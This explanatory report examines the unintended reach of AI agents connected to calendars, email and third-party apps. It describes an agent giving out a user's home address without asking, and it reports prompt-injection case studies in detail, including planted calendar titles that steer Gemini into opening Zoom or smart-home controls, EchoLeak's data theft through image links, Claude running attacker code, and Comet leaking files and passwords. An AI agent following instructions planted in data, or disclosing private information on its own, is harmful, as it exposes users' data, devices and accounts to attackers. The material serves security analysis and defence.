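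People can easily connect work and personal accounts to the same agents. In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) describes connecting Grok Bot to the social network X by signing in on an ordinary login page. McAteer also connected Freshdesk, a customer support service, through a work account, and set up a bot that checks for new support tickets every 15 minutes. Heaton says most Microsoft 365 setups don't stop employees from connecting an agent to work email, and argues that companies should worry about the reverse of Mac's case, in which an agent takes information out of the business.

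Giving each agent its own connections would help, but the user would have to sign in more often and the agents would find it harder to work together. Grok Bot's maker, under the newer name SpaceXSI, also offers a team version that partly separates users. According to the company's *Team Bots* (2026), a shared bot keeps separate memories for each user and keeps their conversations private. Its connections to services such as Salesforce and GitHub can belong to individual users or to the whole team.

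A connection shared by the whole team could turn the bot into a confused deputy. Suppose a manager connects the bot to Salesforce with an account that can open every customer's contract. A new employee who can't open those contracts could ask the bot about one, and the bot might answer using the manager's access. If the employee asks in a shared Slack channel, everyone there can read the answer. To prevent this, the bot would need to check what the person asking is allowed to see, as well as what its own account can open.

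Separate connections wouldn't necessarily have helped Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, because his agent shared private information in the app he had asked it to use. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Robb had Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling him. The buyer turned up late at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there.

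The buyer had simply asked for the address. Robb wanted Muse to answer messages, and sellers often have to tell buyers where to collect things. But permission to send messages didn't establish whether Muse could reveal his address or should ask him first. An agent can repeat anything it knows about its user in any app where it can write.

### Apps that share a conversation

A language model bases each step on its *context*, the text it has to work with so far. In a chat with several connected apps, the context includes the user's requests, the results from each app and the model's own replies. Text from one app can therefore influence what the model does in another, even if the apps aren't directly connected to each other.

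*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studies this in ChatGPT Apps, which lets outside developers offer apps inside ChatGPT. The catalogue grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026, with 369 new ones in March. Each app provides tools that the model can call, such as a flight search. A user might ask for a flight to Tokyo and then ask ChatGPT to put the departure in a calendar. The model takes the flight details from the flight app's result and uses them in a call to the calendar app.

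Sharing a conversation between apps is convenient, but the model can't reliably tell which app supplied which text. ChatGPT's model is supposed to follow the platform's instructions first, then the user's, and give the least weight to text from apps. This ranking doesn't separate one app from another, and Wang and colleagues found that an app could give its own text a higher rank.

To do this, the app uses a function OpenAI provides for adding a message to the conversation. Ordinary apps use it to, for example, ask the model to write a practice sentence after a vocabulary quiz. The researchers found that it also accepted two options missing from OpenAI's documentation. One gave the message the same rank as the platform's instructions, and the other hid it from the user. A malicious app could combine them to give the model an order the user would never see.

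Wang and colleagues tried two styles of attack. In the *conditional* style, the hidden message takes effect only when the user asks for something. They used it to make a genuine booking app search for hotels in Osaka when the user wanted one in Tokyo. In the *imperative* style, the message tells the model to call another app's tools immediately, with values chosen by the attacker, even if the user hasn't asked for anything.

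The researchers demonstrated both styles on six ChatGPT models, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The hidden message stays in the conversation, so it can affect requests the user makes much later. By then the user may have forgotten the malicious app, and the wrong result appears to come from the genuine one.

A connected app is also available in later chats, and ChatGPT can call it without the user selecting it. If someone connected a booking app for a holiday in March, an attacker could still reach it in September. Disconnecting apps after use would reduce the risk but also remove much of the convenience.

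Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, but the two undocumented options still worked when they wrote the paper. In their view, the underlying weakness is in the design, because the shared context that lets apps work together also lets one app mislead the model about another.

Blocking the two options would be a sensible first step, and the researchers propose also labelling each message with the app it came from. A malicious app could no longer hide its message or present it as an instruction from the platform. But it could still add ordinary text, and the effect of that text would depend on how much weight the model gave it. Removing the function would break many harmless apps. Reviewing apps before publication can't fully solve the problem either, since some fetch their message text from their own servers while running. For a lasting fix, Wang and colleagues recommend bigger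 changes, such as dividing the context between apps or using capabilities like Hardy's.

The user chose to connect the booking app, unlike Chrome in the earlier example. The user's permission therefore covers the app, and may well cover searching for hotels, but it doesn't cover searching in Osaka when the user asked for Tokyo. If the system checks only whether ChatGPT may use the booking app, it will allow the wrong search.

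A permission prompt for each call would help more against the imperative style, because a request to use the booking app would surprise a user who hadn't mentioned hotels. In the conditional style, the user has just asked for a hotel and expects the prompt, so the prompt would help only if it showed the city and the user read it before pressing Allow.

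## How ordinary calendar and email tasks reach other apps

Calendar and mail services send one another messages automatically, so an agent can affect other apps without clicking a link. Suppose Lena gives an agent permission to use only her calendar. On Thursday she has a budget review with Priya, a colleague, and Tom, a client whose company uses a different calendar service. She has booked a room and attached a spreadsheet to the event. Lena tells the agent to move the review to Friday at ten and add Omar, another colleague. The agent makes only those two changes.

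### What happens when the meeting moves

When an agent changes an event, the calendar server automatically notifies everyone else involved. Daboo and Desruisseaux (2012) call this "implicit scheduling" in *Scheduling Extensions to CalDAV*. CalDAV is a standard for connecting calendar programs to calendar servers. When a program saves a changed event, the server compares the old and new versions for each guest to determine who needs a message.

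*iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009) specifies what those messages contain. A REQUEST message can invite people to an event or reschedule it. Each event has an identifier and a revision number. Priya's calendar already has an event with this identifier but a lower revision number, so her calendar program moves the review to Friday. Omar's calendar has no event with that identifier, so he gets a new invitation.

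Tom uses a different service, so his message goes by email. *iCalendar Message-Based Interoperability Protocol (iMIP)* (Melnikov, 2010) describes how calendar data travels inside an ordinary email, preferably with a readable version for mail programs that can't use the data.

An invitation can change a guest's calendar before the guest does anything. Under CalDAV, the server normally adds incoming invitations to the guest's calendar automatically. Google Calendar also puts a copy of the event on the guest's calendar, and Google notes that the guest's own sharing settings determine who else can see it. If Omar shares his calendar with his whole team, the team may learn about the budget review.

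The invitation usually includes the event's notes. If Lena wrote "possible cuts to Omar's team" in them two weeks ago, Omar can now read that. She could have made the same mistake herself, but she would have had the event open and could have seen the note.

The room also has a calendar. Microsoft lets administrators give a room its own mailbox, and the server accepts or rejects bookings depending on whether the room is free. When the review moves, the server updates the room's calendar. Someone else can then book the room for Thursday, so Lena may not get it back if she changes her mind.

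The table lists the effects, including two that occur only in some setups.

| Effect | Where it happens | Does "calendar" suggest it? | Did Lena ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review moves to Friday | Lena's calendar | Yes | Yes |
| Priya's copy moves | Priya's calendar | Not clearly | By implication |
| Tom gets an email | Tom's inbox | No | By implication |
| Omar gets an invitation with Lena's notes | Omar's calendar and often his inbox | No | The invitation, but not the notes |
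| The room's booking changes | The room's calendar | Not clearly | By implication |
| The service may create a video meeting | Google Meet or Microsoft Teams | No | No |
| Guests may get access to the spreadsheet | Google Drive or similar storage | No | Perhaps |

Lena would welcome most of this, since Tom would still turn up on Thursday if the agent moved the review without telling him. But she gave the permission before she made the request, and it also covers requests and mistakes she hasn't thought of yet. If the event had no guests, room or attachment, the same change would affect only her calendar. So the agent's reach depends on what each event contains, which the permission prompt can't show.

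### Which effects can be switched off

A connector for Google Calendar can set which guests are notified about a change to an event. According to Google's reference page *Events*, the `sendUpdates` setting has three values: `all` notifies every guest, `externalOnly` notifies only guests who don't use Google Calendar, and `none` notifies nobody. An older version of the setting came with a warning that some emails might still go out when it was off.

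Switching off notifications doesn't stop other people's calendars from changing. Google (2018) explained that guests who use Google Calendar get the new details whatever the organiser chooses. The on-screen "Don't send" option applies only to those guests, so Tom, who doesn't use Google Calendar, would still get an email. A connector that set notifications to `none` could prevent that email, but Tom's calendar would then show the wrong day.

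Microsoft gives connectors less choice about notifying guests. Connectors reach Outlook calendars through an interface called Microsoft Graph, and the server emails the guests when a connector creates an event. Microsoft's *Update event* describes who gets which update but lists no setting to stop them. Developers ask for one in the forum thread *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, where a commenter calls its absence "baffling" because an older Microsoft interface had it. Nylas, which connects software to several calendar services, can't offer the option for Outlook either. A reply in its forum thread *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API* says that trying to turn off notifications for Outlook returns an error.

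The order of the agent's steps also affects how many emails guests receive. If a change through Graph affects only the guest list, Microsoft sends the update only to guests whose entries changed. If the agent moves the review to Friday and then adds Omar, he gets one invitation, for Friday. If it adds him before moving the review, he gets an invitation for Thursday and then a correction. Changing a recurring meeting can send more emails, one for the series and one for each date that someone had edited separately.

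When an organiser has changed an event in the Outlook app but hasn't sent the updates, Microsoft marks the event as a draft. However, Microsoft's *Sending meeting updates with REST calendar sharing feature in legacy Outlook* explains that the older Outlook for Mac stopped asking organisers before it sent updates. An agent using that version wouldn't see a dialog where it could stop and check with Lena.

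CalDAV lets a program turn off the server's messages to individual guests. If the program does this for a guest the server has already been messaging, the server sends that guest a cancellation. An agent that turned off messages to Priya to avoid sending her an email would instead cause the server to send her a cancellation for the review.

Petri's *Exchange Online Calendar Auto-Processing Vexes Some Users* describes a change to Microsoft's mail and calendar server that adds certain meeting updates, such as a new video link, to guests' calendars without putting a message in their inboxes. Guests don't have to accept the same meeting twice, but they may not notice a wrong link.

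Connectors have more control over video meetings than over emails. Google used to add a Meet link automatically when outside software created an event, but stopped because people were getting video meetings they hadn't intended. A connector now has to request the link. Microsoft Graph doesn't create an online meeting by default either, but once a connector turns the option on, Graph ignores attempts to turn it off. An agent can also break an existing online meeting by tidying the event's notes, because Outlook keeps the joining details there.

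Sharing a file through a calendar event often requires a second permission. An attachment in Google Calendar is typically a link to a Google Drive file, and that file has its own list of people who can open it. Cronofy, another company that connects calendars, requests a Drive scope as well as a calendar scope to attach files. In Google Calendar's own interface, the organiser is typically offered the option to give guests access when saving the event, so an agent that accepts changes permissions in Drive without opening Drive.

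| Effect | Switching it off through a connector | Switching it off on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Email to guests | Google: yes. Microsoft Graph: no | Google: only for guests who use Google Calendar. Outlook: in some versions |
| Changes to guests' calendars | Google: not for guests who use Google Calendar. Microsoft Graph: no | Google: not for guests who use Google Calendar. Outlook: only by holding the update back |
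| A new video meeting | Yes, because the connector has to request it | Depends on the user's settings |
| Access to an attached file | Usually, by withholding the file permission | Usually, by declining the offer to share |

A setting helps only if the connector uses it well, and the connector's developers can change how it does so. Agno's *Automate attendee communications in Google Calendar workflows* (2025) announced that its tools for building agents could now notify guests when an agent created, changed or deleted an event. An agent could then send emails it hadn't sent before, with no change to its calendar scope.

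OpenWork Labs' *Edit or reschedule an Outlook calendar event* describes a connector that changes an event only if the request includes `confirmNotifications: true`, because guests may get emails. This requirement reminds the agent about the emails, but the agent can fill in the value itself, so it might never ask Lena.

An agent using a connector can also remove guests by accident. A new guest list sent to Google replaces the old one, so a request that lists only Omar removes Priya and Tom. This would be an error by the model or the connector, but Lena's calendar permission allows the removal.

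### Sending email without a mail permission

The review shows that an agent can cause email to go out without any mail permission. Google describes the Gmail scope for sending as "Send email on your behalf". Its description of the calendar scope, "View and edit events on all your calendars", doesn't mention email, but that scope lets a connector change an event and notify the guests by email.

Narrower calendar scopes may not prevent this. Google accepts any of four scopes for changing an event, and one covers only calendars that the connector created. An agent with that scope couldn't change Lena's budget review, but it could create an event on its own calendar and invite people to it.

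Microsoft's permissions overlap in the same way. Nylas' *oauth scopes for email explained* lists `Mail.Send` as the permission for sending email and `Calendars.ReadWrite` as the one for calendars. But creating an event requires only `Calendars.ReadWrite`, and Microsoft's server then emails the guests.

An agent can also choose who receives such an email by adding guests, and what it says by writing the event's title and notes. The email looks like an invitation, which limits its use, but it could still reveal confidential figures to a client. Guests can send text back by including a comment when they accept or decline (Daboo).

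The email may even go out in someone else's name. Microsoft's *Create Outlook events in a shared or delegated calendar* shows how a person can send an invitation on behalf of someone who has shared a calendar with them. If Lena manages her boss's calendar and her agent has permission for shared calendars, it can invite people on her boss's behalf. The scheduling standards let a message name the person who sent it for someone else, but Melnikov points out that they provide no way to verify that the sender had permission.

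In CalDAV, Daboo and Desruisseaux include a separate permission for inviting people. Someone who can edit another person's calendar also needs the right to send invitations from it before making a change that triggers messages. They had human assistants in mind, but the same division would suit agents. Lena could let an agent rearrange her own appointments and keep the right to contact other people for herself. But an agent that signs in as Lena gets both rights, because the server can't distinguish it from her.

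Google already makes a similar distinction for service accounts, which belong to software instead of people. Those created since March 2020 can invite guests only if an administrator has let them act for the organisation's users. The ordinary calendar scopes that Lena would approve for an agent have no such condition.

### Email that changes calendars and settings

An agent with only an email permission can also change calendars. An invitation is an email containing calendar data, so software that can send email can send invitations. Attackers use this to put events with planted instructions on people's calendars, but ordinary email can also add events. Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event* mentions events that Google Calendar creates automatically from Gmail. Suppose Lena asks an agent with access only to her Gmail to book a hotel by email. When the hotel sends a confirmation,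 Google Calendar may add the stay, and colleagues who can see her calendar would then learn that she will be away.

Some services also turn emails into actions. A reply to a notification from a project site may appear there as a comment that everyone on the project can read. An email to a support address may open a ticket.

A forwarding rule keeps sending emails after the agent has finished the task. Suppose Lena asks the agent to send her invoices to her accountant, and it creates a filter that forwards every email containing the word "invoice". Months later, the filter forwards a bill from a private clinic. It would do this even if Lena had removed the agent's permission, because the filter is stored in her mailbox.

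Connectors have an advantage here because Google has a separate scope for changing settings and filters. A connector that can only read and send mail can't create the filter. Google also reserves the most sensitive settings, such as who else can manage the mailbox, for software that an organisation's administrators have authorised. An agent working on the screen with permission to use Lena's email app can generally open the settings as she can. Gmail does ask the owner of a new forwarding address to confirm it before forwarding starts, which protects against most typing errors but not against a rule that sends too much to the right person.

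When the agent unsubscribes Lena from a newsletter, it presses a button in the email app and changes a record at another company. With one-click unsubscribing, the mail program can send the request itself without opening a browser. A read-only connector can find the unsubscribe link but can't use it. Confirmation links can be as risky as the link that approved the expense claim.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

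Many websites treat access to a mailbox as proof of identity. To reset Lena's password, someone enters her email address on a site's reset page. The site emails her a link, and whoever opens it can usually choose a new password without knowing the old one. Other sites let people sign in with an emailed code or link instead of a password.

What an agent can do with these emails depends on what else it can use:

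| The agent can use | Sign-in code | Sign-in link | Password reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a read-only mail connector | Can read it but not enter it | Can read it but not open it | Can't complete it |
| Only an email app on the screen | Can read it but not enter it | Can open it in the default browser | Can open the page but not type a new password |
| Mail and a browser it controls | Can sign in | Can sign in | Can complete it, unless the site asks for further proof |

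In the second case, the agent may sign Lena's browser in to an account that the agent itself can't see. In the third, it can reach accounts whose passwords Lena never gave it. If she asks for a receipt from an airline whose website requires a code, the agent could fetch the code from her inbox and sign in. Lena may be delighted, but the airline uses the code to check that the account's owner is present, and the agent can pass that check without her. If it reset her password to get the receipt, it would go beyond her request and might lock her out on her phone.

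Read-only access to a mailbox is therefore more powerful than it sounds. Google puts the scope for reading Gmail in its strictest category, "restricted", while the scope for sending is only "sensitive". It also offers a scope that covers labels and headers but not the body of an email. An agent with only that scope couldn't see most codes and reset links, though some sites put the code in the subject line. It also couldn't summarise Lena's mail.

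Gmail has no scope that grants access to all mail except sign-in codes and password resets. A connector could remove those messages before the model sees them, but it would have to recognise them from thousands of websites. Lena can protect her most important accounts by replacing emailed codes with passkeys, which are sign-in credentials stored on her devices or in a password manager. This works only if the site doesn't also let someone bypass the passkey by requesting an email.

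## Calendar invitations and emails that carry planted instructions

An attacker who plants text to mislead an agent has to get the agent to read it. Calendars and inboxes make this easy because strangers can write to them and agents read them to answer routine questions, such as what is on today or whether any new emails matter. The user may never see the planted text, since people tend to glance at an invitation's title and time while an agent reads all of it.

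Google Calendar users can choose to have invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only once they have answered by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, doubt that the stricter settings protect many people. Google warns that the known-senders option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage users from choosing it. Some likely attackers, such as a jealous spouse or a former friend, are also known senders.

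Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attack scenarios against three assistants that run on Google's Gemini models: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The attacker needs the victim's email address and an ordinary computer. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, mostly by planting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. They call these "1/2-click" attacks because the user only has to do something they would do anyway.

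| Class of attack | What the planted text affects | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abusive replies, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Later conversations, through the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The service that the text came from | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Another service connected to the assistant | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
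| Automatic app invocation | Another app on the phone | Streaming video, locating the user, downloading a file, leaking meetings, leaking emails, spreading a worm |

The researchers didn't carry out all 14 attacks themselves. Someone else had already demonstrated the memory attack on Gemini. The worm is an extrapolation from the email leak. An attacker who could extract a victim's contacts could send the same planted text to each of them.

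### From an invitation to a Zoom call

In the Zoom attack, the user asks Gemini about upcoming events, thanks it for the answer, and ends up on video in the attacker's meeting.

Gemini's central model plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised components, such as those for Google Calendar and Google Home. Google had already prevented these components from starting one another and kept each one's working text private. But each component has to return its results to the central model. When the user asks about upcoming events, those results contain the event titles, including the one the attacker wrote.

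| Step | Permission used |
|---|---|
| The attacker sends an invitation, which appears on the user's calendar | The user's setting for incoming invitations |
| The user asks about upcoming events, and Gemini reads the calendar | Gemini's access to Google Calendar |
| The planted title reaches the central model, with an instruction to wait for an ordinary reply | No further permission, because Gemini already has the text |
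| The user says thanks, and Gemini opens a link to a Zoom meeting | Gemini's permission to open links and apps on Android |
| Android passes the link to Zoom | Zoom's status as the handler for its own links |
| Zoom joins the attacker's meeting and streams video | Zoom's access to the camera, which the user gave it for their own calls |

Waiting for the user's reply helps the attack get past a common defence. Some assistants settle on a plan before they read any outside text, so that the text can't add steps to the task. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers can get around this by planting an instruction that takes effect later. When the user says thanks, the assistant makes a new plan based on a conversation that now includes the planted instruction.

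For this attack, Gemini only had to open a link. It didn't need access to the camera because Zoom already had it. Gemini and Zoom were both confused deputies, since Gemini used its authority to open links on the attacker's behalf and Zoom then used its authority over the camera.

The attack worked through emails as well as calendar invitations. It worked only on Android, where the assistant had permission to start other apps.

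### The browser and the home

In one test, the same method made Gemini open a web page that the researchers controlled in the phone's browser. Their server could estimate the phone's location from its internet address, and the page started downloading a file.

In another test, the researchers used two invitations. The first made Gemini add the titles of the user's meetings to a web address in its answer. The second made Gemini open that address when the user said thanks, which sent six meeting titles to the researchers' server. A similar attack by email leaked the subject of another message. Lena's diagnosis reached the conference organisers the same way in the earlier example, but here an attacker chose the destination.

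In the smart-home attacks, Gemini used its existing connection to Google Home rather than opening another app on the phone. After the user thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. If the user had approved Google Home for Gemini, a check on which services Gemini may use would have allowed all of these actions.

### What the risk scores measure

Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios with a method they adapted from a security standard for cars. Each scenario's impact rating is based on the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The Zoom attack's impact is rated critical because it streams live video of the user, while turning on the boiler is rated moderate.

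The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. They cover the equipment, expertise and prior knowledge the attacker needs, how long the attack takes to prepare, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the user has to do. For a typical attack in the paper, the calculation is:

(3 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A table then combines likelihood and impact into an overall risk, which is critical for the Zoom attack and high for the boiler attack.

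The researchers report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but they rate ten of the 14 scenarios they list in that range, which is 71%. The higher figure may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for email, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%.

These percentages are the researchers' ratings of the scenarios they chose. They don't show how often such attacks occur or succeed. "Very likely" here means an attack would be easy to mount.

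The researchers then reassessed the risks, assuming several defences were in place, such as stricter separation between Gemini's components and a confirmation before the assistant acts on outside data. They judged that an attacker would need deep expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Six scenarios fell to medium risk, four to low and four to very low.

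That result depends heavily on the assumptions. The new likelihood score is 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 limit of the "unlikely" band. If an attacker could prepare in under a month, the score would be 1.33, which counts as "moderately likely", and the Zoom attack would be high-risk again. The researchers also estimated the effect of their own proposed defences without testing them, so the lower ratings are weak evidence of how well the protections Google later deployed work.

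### How Google responded

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy fixes. In a statement included in the paper, Google says it introduced or improved several defences:

- Gemini asks for confirmation before potentially risky operations, including those that involve Workspace data, cross from one app to another or control a device.
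- Gemini checks web addresses under rules about how far to trust them, and removes suspicious ones.
- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in the content that Gemini reads.

Google says it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences worked. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", which understates them, because the researchers had recorded videos of attacks on the assistants the public was using.

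The confirmations are probably the most useful defence against the Zoom attack, because someone who has just thanked Gemini for reading out a calendar would be surprised to be asked about joining a call. The rules for web addresses may help less, since the link led to the real Zoom. They suit the browser attacks better, because those used the address of an unfamiliar server.

### How an attack moves between apps

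Nassi also wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain* with Brodt and others, which places the Zoom attack in a longer history. The paper calls planted instructions that behave like malware "promptware" and divides such attacks into seven stages. The attacker gets text into the model's context, overcomes its safety training, explores what the model can reach, makes the instructions persist, controls them remotely, spreads them to other systems and does the intended harm. Attackers can skip stages, and the Zoom attack skips exploration and remote control.

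The stage that matters most for app permissions is when an attack spreads to other systems, which security researchers call *lateral movement*. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds on a single device. In the first, text that enters through one component of an assistant causes another component to act, as when a calendar title led the assistant to open the windows. In the second, the assistant uses its operating-system permissions to start a separate app, such as Zoom. Planted text can also move to other people's devices, such as when an email assistant copies it into the messages it sends.

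Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In seven of them, an email or a calendar entry was one of the entry points.

| Period | Cases | Cases with lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 |

The increase is what one would expect as companies connect assistants to more services. But the researchers selected prominent cases, most of them demonstrations, so the numbers partly reflect what security researchers chose to investigate. Their definition of lateral movement also includes spreading between users and through shared code, so only some of the 11 cases involve one app affecting another on the same device.

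### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats to answer their questions. The security group Aim Labs showed in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) that one email from outside the organisation could make Copilot leak some of this data.

The attack starts with an email that the employee never has to open. When the employee later asks Copilot about something ordinary, such as the rules on taking leave, Copilot searches for relevant material and finds the attacker's email, which is long and covers many workplace topics so that it matches many questions. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed the email because the instructions seemed meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

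The email instructs Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image. When the employee's browser displays Copilot's answer, it automatically tries to load the image, which sends the information out.

Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format. The web page allowed images only from a list of trusted addresses, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any other address on request, so the attacker could use it to pass the data on.

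Ravia calls the central flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot acted as a confused deputy here too.

The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the fix in May. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

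Aim Labs isn't consistent about whether organisations could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the group's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs also writes, in the Q&A on its *EchoLeak* page, that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would presumably have blocked the attack, but it would also have prevented Copilot from answering questions about customers' messages.

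In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on the Aim Labs report, Willison describes EchoLeak as another example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is exposed to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send data out. An agent with access only to a mailbox can meet all three conditions, because it reads both private messages and messages from strangers, and can send replies.

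A year later, Microsoft disclosed another flaw of the same general type. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a way for an unauthorised attacker to extract information from Copilot, but doesn't specify whether the attack begins with an email.

### Cases disclosed in 2026

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini through calendar invitations. According to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, when the user asked about upcoming events, planted text in an invitation made Gemini create a new event containing details of the user's private meetings. Gemini also added the attacker to the event, who could then read the details.

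Çıtak's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that the attack got past Gemini's existing defences. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes the flaw as now mitigated. A calendar can already send information to other people, so Gemini didn't need to open a link or another app.

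#### Claude and a calendar event that ran code

In February 2026 the browser security company LayerX showed how a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code. Its report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, concerns extensions for Claude's desktop app. These extensions run on the user's computer with the user's full privileges and no sandbox.

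Researchers at LayerX asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code. Claude read them through its Google Calendar connector and carried them out with Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10, the maximum.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. That condition probably means far fewer people were exposed than the 10,000 in the report's title.

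Anthropic is right that the user approved the extension, but someone who lets Claude run commands without asking presumably expects those commands to serve their own requests. However, this user did ask Claude to deal with the events. If Lena had written the same instructions in her own calendar as a reminder, she might have wanted Claude to run the code. Whether Claude should run it depends on who wrote the event, and neither the calendar permission nor the extension's permission covers that.

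#### Comet, local files and a password manager

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation could make that agent steal files from the user's computer.

The calendar entry looked like an ordinary invitation to a job interview, with the planted text far below the visible details. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent opened the attacker's website in the background. Instructions on the site described searching the computer's files as a step in accepting the invitation. The agent found a file of passwords, opened it and sent the contents to the attacker's server as part of a web address. In one version Comet warned the user after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning.

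The researchers developed the attack by sending invitations between two of their own accounts and adjusting the text until it worked reliably. A real attacker could do the same, so the victim might receive only the final version.

Perplexity classified the flaw as critical and blocked the agent from opening local file addresses, whatever its instructions. In January 2026 Zenity Labs found that another form of the same addresses still worked. Perplexity blocked that form too, and the researchers confirmed the fix on 13 February. Users can still open their files in Comet, but they can't have the agent open them this way. The block removes a useful function, but it gives much firmer protection than telling the model to be careful.

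A second report in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* series describes an attack that uses the same kind of invitation to reach 1Password, a password manager. It works only if the user has 1Password's browser extension installed and unlocked. In the researchers' tests, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in to the 1Password website automatically. The agent could then open the user's vault, display a password and send it to the attacker.

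In a more serious version, the agent changed the 1Password account's own password and sent the attacker the new login details, including the secret key needed to log in on a new device. A second login factor would have kept the attacker out of the account, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from leaking individual passwords from the open vault.

1Password concluded that the flaw wasn't in its own product, but it added two protective settings. Users can turn off automatic sign-in to its website, and can require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. The confirmation appears in a window the agent can't see, so the agent can't answer the prompt itself.

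Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let users block it from websites they choose. Zenity Labs considers the website block the strongest of these, since it would have prevented the whole attack. But when Zenity Labs published, the block and both of 1Password's settings were off by default, so users who had never heard of the attack would probably have left them off.

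Zenity (2026) announced the two attacks in March as part of a family of flaws in AI browsers from several companies. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* also reports that the flaws affected more than one browser before the companies patched them.

### Had the user approved the final app?

| Attack | Where it ended | Had the user approved this for the agent? | Response |
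|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Zoom | A video call | Not separately. Gemini could open links, and Zoom could use the camera | Google added confirmations and other defences |
| Gemini and the browser | The attacker's server | Not separately. Gemini could open links | The same |
| Gemini and the home | Windows, boiler and lights | Yes, through Google Home | The same |
| EchoLeak | The attacker's server, by way of the browser and Teams | Copilot could read the data, but nobody had approved sending it out | Microsoft fixed it |
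| Gemini and a new event | The user's calendar, visible to the attacker | Yes | Google mitigated it |
| Claude and a calendar event | An extension that runs commands | Yes, without prompts | Anthropic declined to change it |
| Comet and local files | The user's files, then the attacker's server | Not separately. The browser could open files | Perplexity blocked the agent's access |
| Comet and 1Password | The password vault, then the attacker's server | The user had installed and unlocked the extension | Both companies added optional protections |

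In every case, text from an outsider changed what the agent did during an ordinary request. The agent then used access that it or another program already had, so the attacker didn't need to steal a password or break into an app.

A separate approval for each app would have helped most in the Zoom case, because a user who had approved only the calendar could have refused access to Zoom. It would have helped little in the smart-home, new-event and Claude cases, where the user had already approved the app that caused the harm.

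## What current products and operating systems check

On a computer, both the product an agent belongs to, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and the operating system can limit the agent. In 2026 Apple in particular became stricter about which apps an agent may see and operate. These checks do much less to control what happens when an approved app opens another app or sends it something.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude

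Claude asks the user before it uses each app, but if Anthropic or the user has blocked the app, the request fails automatically. Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. A block is safer than a prompt for an app that Claude should never use, because a tired user can't press Allow by mistake. But most brokers also have a website, and a link in an email could still open that site in Chrome with the user signed in.

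Claude's level of control also depends on the type of app. In Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, browsers, terminals and code editors have the limits described earlier, trading platforms are view-only, and Claude has full control of everything else. Anthropic's November help page doesn't mention these levels and lists trading platforms as blocked, so the levels may have changed.

"Everything else" includes email, calendar and chat apps. The levels reflect what Claude could do inside each app, but the most serious effects of using these apps often occur outside them.

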